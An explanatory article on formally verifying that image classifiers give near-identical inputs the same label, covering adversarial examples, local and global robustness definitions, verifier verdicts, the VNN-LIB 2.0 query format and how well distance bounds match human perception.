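# Verifying that neural networks classify near-identical inputs alike

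## Near-identical images, different labels: the problem and the basic terms

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. The property researchers have studied most concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". A classifier should give the same label to two pictures that a person cannot tell apart, but many classifiers do not.

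The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel by the same amount, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. They raised or lowered each pixel, whichever they calculated would increase the error of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the day. The altered photograph looks exactly like the original, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the pair and notes the change in label.

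Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is a fault even though the two files differ. An 8-bit image already discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than that, at least when the classes are as far apart as pandas and gibbons. A classifier can have this fault and still be highly accurate on ordinary test pictures, because altered pictures of this kind almost never occur by chance.

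### From pixels to a margin

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, the format of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 grey levels between 0 and 255. Software usually divides each by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class (ten scores for the ten digits), and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

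A neural network computes the scores layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and verification takes them as given. The usual nonlinear function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) stress that these steps are simple, but that it is hard to determine what thousands of them do together.

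The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image of a digit scores 9.2 for "3", 7.0 for "8" and less for everything else, its margin is 2.2. After the image is altered, the margin is still calculated with "3" as the reference, so a negative margin means that another class scores higher and the label has changed. Liu and colleagues also count a margin of exactly zero, a tie, as a failure, because they require the right class to score strictly higher than the rest.

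### Measuring how far apart two images are

A program cannot check whether two images "look the same", so researchers measure the distance between them instead. The two most common distances are l∞ and l2. The l∞ distance (read "L-infinity") is the largest change made to any single pixel. The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The largest distance allowed is called the radius, written ε, and the images within that distance of the original form the perturbation set.

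A common choice is the l∞ distance with ε = 8/255. Every pixel may then independently rise or fall by up to eight grey levels. A pixel at level 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but one at level 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be an image. The tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties, states this requirement as a separate condition on the altered image.

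The choice of distance affects which changes to an image are allowed. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by eight levels produces an l2 distance of 28 × 8/255, or about 0.88. The same l2 limit would also allow a single pixel to change by 224 levels, nearly from black to white, whereas an l∞ limit of eight levels would not. The l∞ limit is also practical because its perturbation set is a box, which a solver can represent with linear inequalities. Neither distance was designed to model human sight, and whether either one tracks it is a separate question.

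A change that is tiny in every pixel can have a large effect on a neuron because the contributions from all the pixels add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a neuron with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Pushing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum inside the neuron by ε × m × n. For 784 inputs and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 25m, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.032. With more pixels the increase is larger, but the l∞ distance is still ε. Goodfellow and colleagues consider networks' near-linear behaviour the main cause of the problem.

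### Local robustness

The property that rules out pairs like the panda and the gibbon is local robustness. A classifier f, taken here as the function from picture to label, is locally robust at an input x with radius ε if

for every valid image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars denote the chosen distance. In terms of scores, the margin of the original class must stay above zero throughout the perturbation set, so it is enough to know the smallest margin. An x′ that breaks the condition is called a counterexample.

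Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define robustness this way in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed for provable stability, and note that the definition does not include the true label. If a network misclassifies a picture, a proof of local robustness guarantees that it gives every nearby picture the same wrong label. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which counts a test picture only if the network classifies it correctly and is proved locally robust there at the stated radius.

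### Testing, proving and certifying

Checking local robustness by testing every altered image is impractical because there are too many. Suppose each pixel in a 28×28 image can stay the same or change by one grey level in either direction. Three options for each of 784 pixels give 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. A computer that classified a billion of them every second would need more than 10³⁵⁷ years. This count is an upper bound, since a pure black or pure white pixel can change in only one direction, but even an image made up entirely of such pixels would have 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10²³⁶. If each pixel can change by up to eight grey levels, it has up to seventeen options instead of three, and the upper bound exceeds 10⁹⁶⁴.

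Testing therefore covers only some of the pictures, so a failed search for a counterexample does not rule one out among the rest. Random trials are especially weak evidence. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested a digit classifier with two hidden layers. Deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on the 0–1 scale, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors on those images, so tests using noise alone would have made the network look very stable. Better tests use attacks, which search for the worst case, as the panda calculation did. A network's empirical robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly both without attack and under every attack in a stated set.

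A proof covers the whole perturbation set at once by reasoning about the network's arithmetic instead of running the network on one picture after another. A program that attempts such a proof is called a verifier. In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the field's annual contest, each specification describes what a counterexample would look like, and a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. Each task in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

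The word "certifying" causes some confusion. Many authors use it as a synonym for proving, hence "certified accuracy". Brau and colleagues draw a finer line. Their verifier receives a picture together with a radius and tries to prove robustness at that radius, whereas certification starts from the picture alone and returns some radius within which the label cannot change. A complete verifier can do the second job too, by repeatedly halving the range in which the largest safe radius must lie. (Aviation and medical regulators also certify things, but they mean official approval of a product.)

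Robustness is also different from provable robustness, and Brau and colleagues give two examples. Heavy training on altered pictures may produce a network that is hard to fool but that nobody can prove anything about. For a linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of label, but that distance may be too small to be useful.

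### Three verdicts, and when to believe them

A verifier can return one of three verdicts:

- **Proved**: no counterexample exists in the perturbation set.
- **Violated**: the verifier has found a counterexample.
- **Unknown**: it could not settle the matter, because time ran out or because its approximations were too coarse.

In the literature, "holds" and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) both mean proved, and "sat" (satisfiable) means violated, because the verifier searches for a counterexample.

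A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated" and never "unknown". Neither quality is worth much alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that picks "proved" or "violated" at random is complete. Liu and colleagues rule out the second program by also requiring, as part of completeness, that every "violated" be true. Definitions vary between authors, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

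Of the two definite verdicts, a violation is easier for an outsider to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and read off the label. Trust in a verdict of "proved" rests on the verifier's method and code. The competition's rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept a reported violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample.

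Soundness also depends on how the verifier models the network's arithmetic. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) observe in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which describes the new standard language for writing verification questions, that verifiers often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. A proof about the exact version can in principle fail for the rounded one.

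### Where the problem came from

The discovery came from two lines of work, the older of which was in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how an attacker might evade a classifier by altering an input within a fixed distance. They first tested digits, changing a "3" until a linear support vector machine (an older, simpler classifier) took it for a "7". Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file let them evade the linear classifiers almost every time. Neural networks resisted the basic attack better, mostly because their scores were so flat that the attack's search had no slope to follow, but a modified search did better. The work did not require the altered input to look unchanged to a person.

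Szegedy and colleagues, working independently on deep image networks, added that requirement the same year. They looked for the smallest l2 change that would produce a label of their choosing, and for every network and picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one demonstration, the image network AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two grey levels. The team named such inputs "adversarial examples". Many of them also fooled other networks trained on different pictures, which made it hard to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one training run.

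Formal proof about neural networks is slightly older, and the first work concerned a robot arm. In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of the arm's tip from six joint angles. Every position in its training data lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and its typical error was about 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory. Yet their verifier found joint angles for which the prediction went beyond 0.55 metres, and the tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres. They were checking bounds on an output, not labels, but a classifier with a low average error can also be wrong on particular inputs.

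In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) called a single classification safe if the label stays the same throughout a region around the image, and they built a tool that searches such regions in discrete steps. On a network for German traffic signs, the tool took about 20 minutes to find an altered stop sign that the network classified as a speed limit of 30, and seconds to find an altered "80" sign that it classified as "30". The tool is guaranteed to find any misclassification in the region only if the steps are so small that no label change falls between two of them, and the researchers could not confirm this for large networks. Reluplex, a 2017 solver for ReLU networks, checked the continuous region exactly, without discrete steps, at first for networks of about 300 neurons.

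### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs and two neurons are enough to put all these terms to work. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂. They are not pixels, so they may be negative. The neurons are

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and there are two classes, A and B. Class A has a constant score of 2.5 and class B has the score h₁ + h₂, which makes the margin of A over B

2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

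At the input (0, 0), both neurons are at zero, the margin is 2.5, and the label is A. With the l∞ distance and a radius of 1, the perturbation set is the square in which x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1.

At (0.5, −0.5) the neurons output 0 and 1, and class A wins by a margin of 1.5. At (1, 1) they output 2 and 0, and A wins by only 0.5. Local robustness at (0, 0) requires A to win everywhere in the square, so a counterexample would be a point where h₁ and h₂ add up to more than 2.5. Each neuron can reach 2 somewhere in the square, so robustness depends on whether both can be large at the same point.

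## Stating the property exactly: around one input, or everywhere

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one given input. The aim behind it is broader: a classifier should treat every pair of near-identical pictures alike, including pictures nobody has collected yet. Taken literally, that requirement is

for all valid images x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x′).

No useful classifier can meet this requirement at every input. Brightening every pixel of an all-black picture by one grey level makes no visible difference, so the two pictures must share a label. The same is true of each further level, and after 255 steps the picture is white, so black and white must share a label too. At ε = 8/255, this takes only 32 steps. The same argument connects any panda photograph to any gibbon photograph of the same size, because each pixel can reach its target value within 255 one-level steps.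 The requirement therefore forces every image to have the same label.

In a series of pictures, each can look the same as the next even though the first and last look different. But "has the same label as" is transitive, so if each picture must have the same label as the next, the first and last must share that label too. Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that only degenerate networks, which give all inputs one label, could satisfy the property everywhere.

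A smaller radius does not help. In the two-neuron network, the input (1.2, 0) has a margin of 0.1 and the label A, while (1.3, 0) has a margin of −0.1 and the label B. The label changes at x₁ = 1.25, and inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together. The chain of nearby inputs breaks only where the inputs have gaps, as when a loan application lists a category with no intermediate values. Pixels have no such gaps. Every workable version of the property therefore relaxes the literal requirement.

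### Checking only chosen inputs

Local robustness requires stability only around a finite set of chosen inputs, usually test pictures, so proofs around ten thousand pictures don't establish robustness around another one. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the system will meet in use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs, so specifications approximate them with small regions around known data. The Vehicle tutorial's specification produces a separate verdict for each picture, because a network is unlikely to be robust around all of them.

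Even this weaker requirement can be impossible to meet if the chosen inputs are too close together. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that a network can be locally robust at two inputs with different labels only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the input halfway between them would lie in both perturbation sets and would need two labels. So a network can be correct and locally robust on a whole dataset only if inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

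In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took every picture in four image datasets and found the nearest training picture with a different label, using the l∞ distance on the 0–1 scale. The table gives the smallest distances.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Between training pictures | From test to training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
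| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual radius. Yang and colleagues had to set aside a few bad examples to get this result. They excluded three of SVHN's 73,257 files, which were two copies of one picture with different labels and one picture that was mostly noise. They also excluded three duplicate pairs and two very noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet.

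They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. The classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. A dog picture is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change of less than r, it is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from every other class, so it is still classified as a dog.

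The theorem is about complete classes, including every picture that could ever turn up, while the measurements cover finite collections. Yang and colleagues accept that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. The l∞ distance also makes it easy for pictures to count as far apart, since one strongly differing pixel is enough, and even two photographs of the same dog would usually be distant. Still, the measurements rule out contradictory labels as what prevents networks from being both accurate and robust on these datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training methods.

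### Stable predictions can be wrong

Yang and colleagues call a classifier "astute" at a picture if it gives every image in the perturbation set the true label y, and "robust" if it gives every image the same label as the original. The right-hand side of the formula is y for astuteness and f(x) for robustness. A classifier that labels everything "3" is robust at every input and every radius, but it classifies only about one digit in ten correctly.

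*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) found that some training methods aimed at robustness compare the network's output for an altered picture with the true label. These methods penalise a network for a prediction that is stable but wrong, so what looks like a measure of stability also measures accuracy.

Certified accuracy combines correctness and stability, but it can be computed only on test images, because the inputs a network receives in operation come without true labels. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the network makes its prediction, and that no current approach comes close to this.

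Near a genuine boundary between classes, a network can be wrong to give near-identical inputs the same label. Suppose a handwritten digit is halfway between a 7 and a 9, so that some slightly altered versions should be labeled "9". If a verifier proves that the network labels every version "7", it has proved that the network misclassifies some of them. Casadio and colleagues therefore consider a same-class requirement sensible only where the perturbation set contains no such boundary. They add that this usually holds for benchmark datasets, whose pictures mostly have one clear label.

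### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino and colleagues keep the requirement over the whole input space but add an extra output, written ⊥, which means "no answer". Their version of global robustness is

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, either f(x) = f(x′), or at least one of the two is ⊥.

The chain from black to white no longer forces every picture to have the same label, because the classifier returns no label for part of the chain, and the picture changes by more than ε before it returns one again.

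Their construction uses a Lipschitz bound, a number Kᵢ such that changing the input by a distance d changes the score of class i by at most Kᵢ × d. Suppose class j has the highest score. In the worst case an alteration of size ε lowers that score by Kⱼε and raises a rival's score yᵢ by Kᵢε. The network computes

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all rivals i

and abstains unless the score of j is higher than y⊥. Every definite answer is then locally robust at radius ε. Two different definite answers must be more than 2ε apart, by the halfway-image argument, so using ε/2 in the formula is enough for global robustness at ε.

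In the two-neuron network, moving the input by an l∞ distance d changes each neuron by at most 2d, and therefore the score of class B by at most 4d. The score of class A is constant. With 0.1 in the formula, the rule makes the network abstain unless one class leads by more than 0.4. Along the line x₂ = 0, it answers A when x₁ is below 1.05, answers B when x₁ is above 1.45, and abstains in between. That band is 0.4 wide, although 0.2 would give the same guarantee. The bound of 4 is higher than the score's true maximum rate of change, so the network abstains on some inputs it could answer without losing the guarantee.

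On real data, requiring global robustness can greatly reduce the share of inputs that get a correct answer. For CIFAR-10 and an l2 radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues' network gave the right class the highest score on 77.0% of test pictures, against 85.7% for a network with ordinary training. Once it could abstain, it gave a correct definite answer on only 58.4%. Their MNIST networks scored the right class highest on 99.0% of test pictures and gave a correct definite answer on 95.7% at a radius of 0.3, but these figures were 97.0% and 62.8% at 1.58. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of inputs that get an answer.

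Leino and colleagues observe that their classifier does the same job as an ordinary one that runs a local check on each incoming picture and withholds the answer if the check fails. The guarantee covers new inputs because each one is checked as it arrives. Such a system needs a plan for the pictures it leaves unlabeled.

The guarantee also holds only if each Kᵢ is a true upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for this check were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Such programs often estimate the bound by power iteration, a method of repeated multiplication whose result can be too low. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

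### Requiring stability only where the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues leave the network as it is and exempt its hesitant predictions. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these is the network's confidence, conf(x). The 2024 property, for a threshold κ, is

for all x and x′ within the allowed distance, if conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

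Pairs that straddle a boundary no longer count as violations, provided that the network is unsure on both sides.

Athavale and colleagues tested four small networks, each with up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data: German credit records, US census incomes (the Adult dataset), law school records and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. They varied the distance from 0.001 to 1.0 and the threshold κ from 0.5 to 0.9. For the credit network, their verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75, even at the larger distances. It proved the property for the other three networks at every threshold above 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per proof.

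Those three passes may be less impressive than they look. With two classes, the winning confidence is never below 0.5, so almost the whole literal requirement still applies when the threshold is just above 0.5. By the chain argument, a network that passes can then do little except give the same label to all records that share the same categories. The census network was 77% accurate, and always predicting the lower income would be about 76% accurate on that dataset.

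The method cannot yet handle typical image classifiers. The verifier replaces softmax with an approximation built from straight segments, and the possible error in the confidence grows with the number of classes n, roughly as (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)². This error is zero for two classes, about 0.17 for three, and 0.5 for ten, the number in MNIST. Since the proof also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5, no usable threshold is left at ten classes. Athavale and colleagues put the practical limit at five classes.

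Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect the labels. In the two-neuron network, dividing both scores by ten lowers the confidence at (0, 0) from 0.92 to 0.56 without changing any label. No input labelled A can then reach a threshold of 0.75, so the property guarantees nothing about them. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the network confident almost up to the boundary, and it fails the property there. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence passes vacuously, and they leave the problem to research on calibration, which tries to make confidence match accuracy.

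Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), a partly different team, relaxed the property in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They found that the earlier version could fail even for networks that seem secure, because it counts a drop from a confident "A" to a hesitant "B" as a violation. Their symmetric version requires equal labels only when both predictions are confident. This suits a system that sends doubtful cases to a person, and it amounts to Leino and colleagues' definition with low confidence as the rule for abstaining.

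The new tool, TwoSafe, also handles larger networks. The 2026 team reports that the earlier method handled at most 15 ReLU neurons, while TwoSafe verified networks with 500 neurons in a layer, or with six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. That is still fewer than the 784 inputs of a small MNIST image. The test networks included one that sorts particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity from wearable sensors.

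### Same class, bounded change or an allowed set

A further way to weaken the requirement is to change what must stay the same. Casadio and colleagues compare four conditions that researchers place on the output. With F(x) standing for the network's list of scores, or of probabilities after softmax, each must hold for every x′ within ε of x:

- **Classification robustness:** the correct class has the highest score at x′.
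- **Strong classification robustness:** the probability of the correct class at x′ is at least η.
- **Standard robustness:** ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. Strong classification robustness implies ordinary classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. Neither form of classification robustness implies, or is implied by, standard or Lipschitz robustness, which limit how much the output changes.

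Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small alteration lowers that confidence to 49%, the label changes to "9" even though the output has barely moved. If the alteration raises it to 91%, the label stays the same, but the confidence has risen sharply for no good reason. For a clear digit that starts at 85%, the two kinds of condition tend to agree, since both allow a fall to 83% and rule out a fall to 45%.

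Their experiments show that a network can meet one condition around far more images than another. They trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons and checked 200 test images from each dataset at ε = 0.1. A network trained for Lipschitz robustness on pictures of clothing kept the change in its scores within δ = 10 around every image, but provably kept the right class around only 34% of them. On German traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. The scores could run from −100 to 100, so the leading class could easily change within a limit of 10.

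A bound on the change has the advantage that a network can satisfy it everywhere. On the way from black to white in 32 steps, a score may move by up to δ at each step, and so by up to 32δ in total, without contradiction. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define global robustness as the requirement that a given output changes by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. The definition is intended for controllers, such as adaptive cruise control, where a sudden jump in the output is itself dangerous. For a classifier, the bound is useful only together with the margin. If no score can change by more than δ, a class that leads by more than 2δ keeps its lead.

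A property can also permit more than one label. An allowed-set condition requires f(x′) to belong to a set of acceptable labels S(x). Cordeiro and colleagues describe a property of this kind for ACAS Xu, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks output one of five advisories. When another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network may output any advisory except "clear of conflict". For digits, S could be {7} for clear sevens, {9} for clear nines and {7, 9} for those in between, and a classifier could meet that requirement over the whole input space. However, someone has to supply the sets, whether from people's judgements or from a panel of classifiers.

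### Comparing two copies of the same network

To check local robustness, a verifier searches for one unknown image. To check a global property, it searches for two images that violate the property together, though neither run of the network is wrong by itself. Computer scientists call a requirement on several runs of a program a hyperproperty. If two runs are enough to violate it, they call it a 2-safety property.

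The standard technique turns the pair into a single run of a larger network. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 encoding works as follows:

1. Duplicate every variable and every constraint of the network, so that one copy processes x and the other processes x′.
2. Add constraints that keep x and x′ within the allowed distance of each other.
3. Require the first copy's confidence to exceed κ.
4. For each class i, ask the verifier for a case in which the first copy predicts i and the second does not.

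If no such case exists for any class, the property holds. An existing verifier can check this, but it has to handle twice as many neurons and cover the whole input space instead of a small region around one picture.

Treating the copies separately also ignores the most useful fact about them, that their inputs are close. Take the neuron h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its value in each copy can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so separate calculations allow the copies to differ by up to 2. But if each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, the two sums differ by at most 0.2, and so do the neuron's two values. TwoSafe and SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, both calculate bounds on such differences layer by layer. SABRE, which is sound but incomplete, also splits the problem into cases according to whether a difference is positive or negative. In tests on 817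 problems, including pictures of digits and traffic signs, it solved more than the methods it was compared with.

Until recently, researchers could not state these questions directly in VNN-LIB, the field's common language, because version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Roy and colleagues explain that researchers worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one model file. The merged file did not mark the copies as identical, so the verifier could not reuse bounds from one for the other. It was also not the file that would run in the product.

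Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It allows several network declarations in one query, and the phrase "equal-to" declares that two of them are the same model file. For the two-neuron network, with the score of A first and that of B second, the core of a query about the literal requirement at ε = 0.1 could read:

```
(declare-network f
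  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,2]))

(assert (<= (- X[0,0] U[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[0,1] U[0,1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0,1] X[0,1]) 0.1))
(assert (> Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
(assert (> V[0,1] V[0,0]))
```

The first four assertions keep the two inputs close, and the last two give them the labels A and B. A verifier should return "sat" with a pair such as (1.22, 0) and (1.28, 0). If the model file includes the softmax layer, adding a confidence threshold takes one more assertion. A related phrase, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

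Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, and some in the extended track had only that version. The tools handled most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not recognise. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

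## Whether a distance bound captures what people cannot see

Every version of the robustness property so far uses a distance to approximate whether people can see a difference between two images. Some images within that distance may deserve a different label from the original, as with the digit between a 7 and a 9. The perturbation set may also leave out images that anyone would label the same as the original, such as the original shifted by one pixel, in which case the proof does not cover them.

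### Digits that turn into other digits

An l∞ radius of 0.5 is clearly too large, because it lets every pixel of any image move to mid-grey, so every image's perturbation set contains the same blank grey picture. Researchers have nevertheless proved networks robust on MNIST digits at a radius of 0.4, which is 102 of the 255 grey levels.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched such perturbation sets for images that people would label differently from the original. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example if its correct label has changed but the network's prediction has not, the reverse of an ordinary counterexample. Finding one requires an oracle to decide the correct label, and they used people for this.

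For each test digit, the researchers' program slightly shifted and rotated training pictures of other digits, then used the closest match as a guide for altering the test digit within the radius. It made 100 altered digits for each setting. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

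| Largest change per pixel | Succeeded, made by program | Succeeded, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People all agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The program did better when it could change a few pixels by any amount, succeeding on 55% of digits and changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

These alterations undermine proofs at these radii, although they are easy to see and so do not show that invisible changes can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but the label should have changed on many of these images.

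Training for robustness made this problem worse. Of the 21 digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, and a network trained to withstand attacks of that size agreed on none. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they trained networks at increasing radii. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than an ordinary network.

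People gave a new label to about a fifth of the MNIST digits altered by 0.3, so images with different labels can be much closer together than those in the dataset. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST digits with different labels had suggested that a radius of 0.3 should be harmless. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite collection of such digits might not contain the altered ones. A network can therefore be far too stable, keeping its label when people would change theirs, without losing test accuracy.

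A better distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same correct label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could label each new image by its nearest labelled example and always be right. With any other distance, a radius small enough to exclude every wrong-class image also excludes some right-class ones. Such a radius still works for verification, because the images in the perturbation set must all deserve the same label, but the set does not have to include every image that deserves it.

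### The usual radius on small photographs

The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is much smaller than 0.3, but networks still do badly at it. To find out why, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a curve to predict how robustness would grow. Their best network reached an empirical robust accuracy of 74% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was three points above the previous record. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors.

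They then showed people the altered photographs that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures also levels off near 90%, because the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of them. In one example, a photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who labelled it.

The 10% is the share of attacked images that have changed their meaning, not the share of all images within 8/255. Attacks pick out unusual images, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made by attacking a robust network are especially likely to fool people. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that a few grey levels can matter. But these images still count, because a proof has to hold for every image within the radius. If the estimate is right, a network that agreed with people on every image could not have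 a certified accuracy much above 90% at this radius. Part of the gap between the certified accuracy of today's networks and 100% would therefore be due to a flaw in the specification.

On larger photographs, the same distance can describe very different changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so a radius that covers the noise also covers the pineapple. They also cite a case in which an l∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is a class in that dataset.

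### Counterexamples that are reasonable answers

If the correct label is debatable, a verifier may report a violation that a person would not call a mistake. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6. The verifier found a slightly altered version that the network labels "6", and either answer seems fair. The paper defines an oracle O that returns the set of acceptable labels for an input. A counterexample x′ is a false positive if the network's label f(x′) is in O(x′), and a true positive otherwise.

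To see how common false positives are, researchers ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on six networks from the verification competition. They checked three MNIST digit classifiers at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and three CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers at 0.03. With 1,000 pictures from each dataset, the verifier produced more than 5,500 counterexamples. That was too many for people to label, so the researchers used an ensemble of other networks as the oracle, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. The ensemble accepts a label if about 30% of its members choose it (three of the nine or four of the 13).

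The reported false-positive rates by this measure are 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. Each rate matches the counts for only one network at one radius (48 of 695 counterexamples for MNIST and 12 of 615 for CIFAR-10). Pooling all the networks gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

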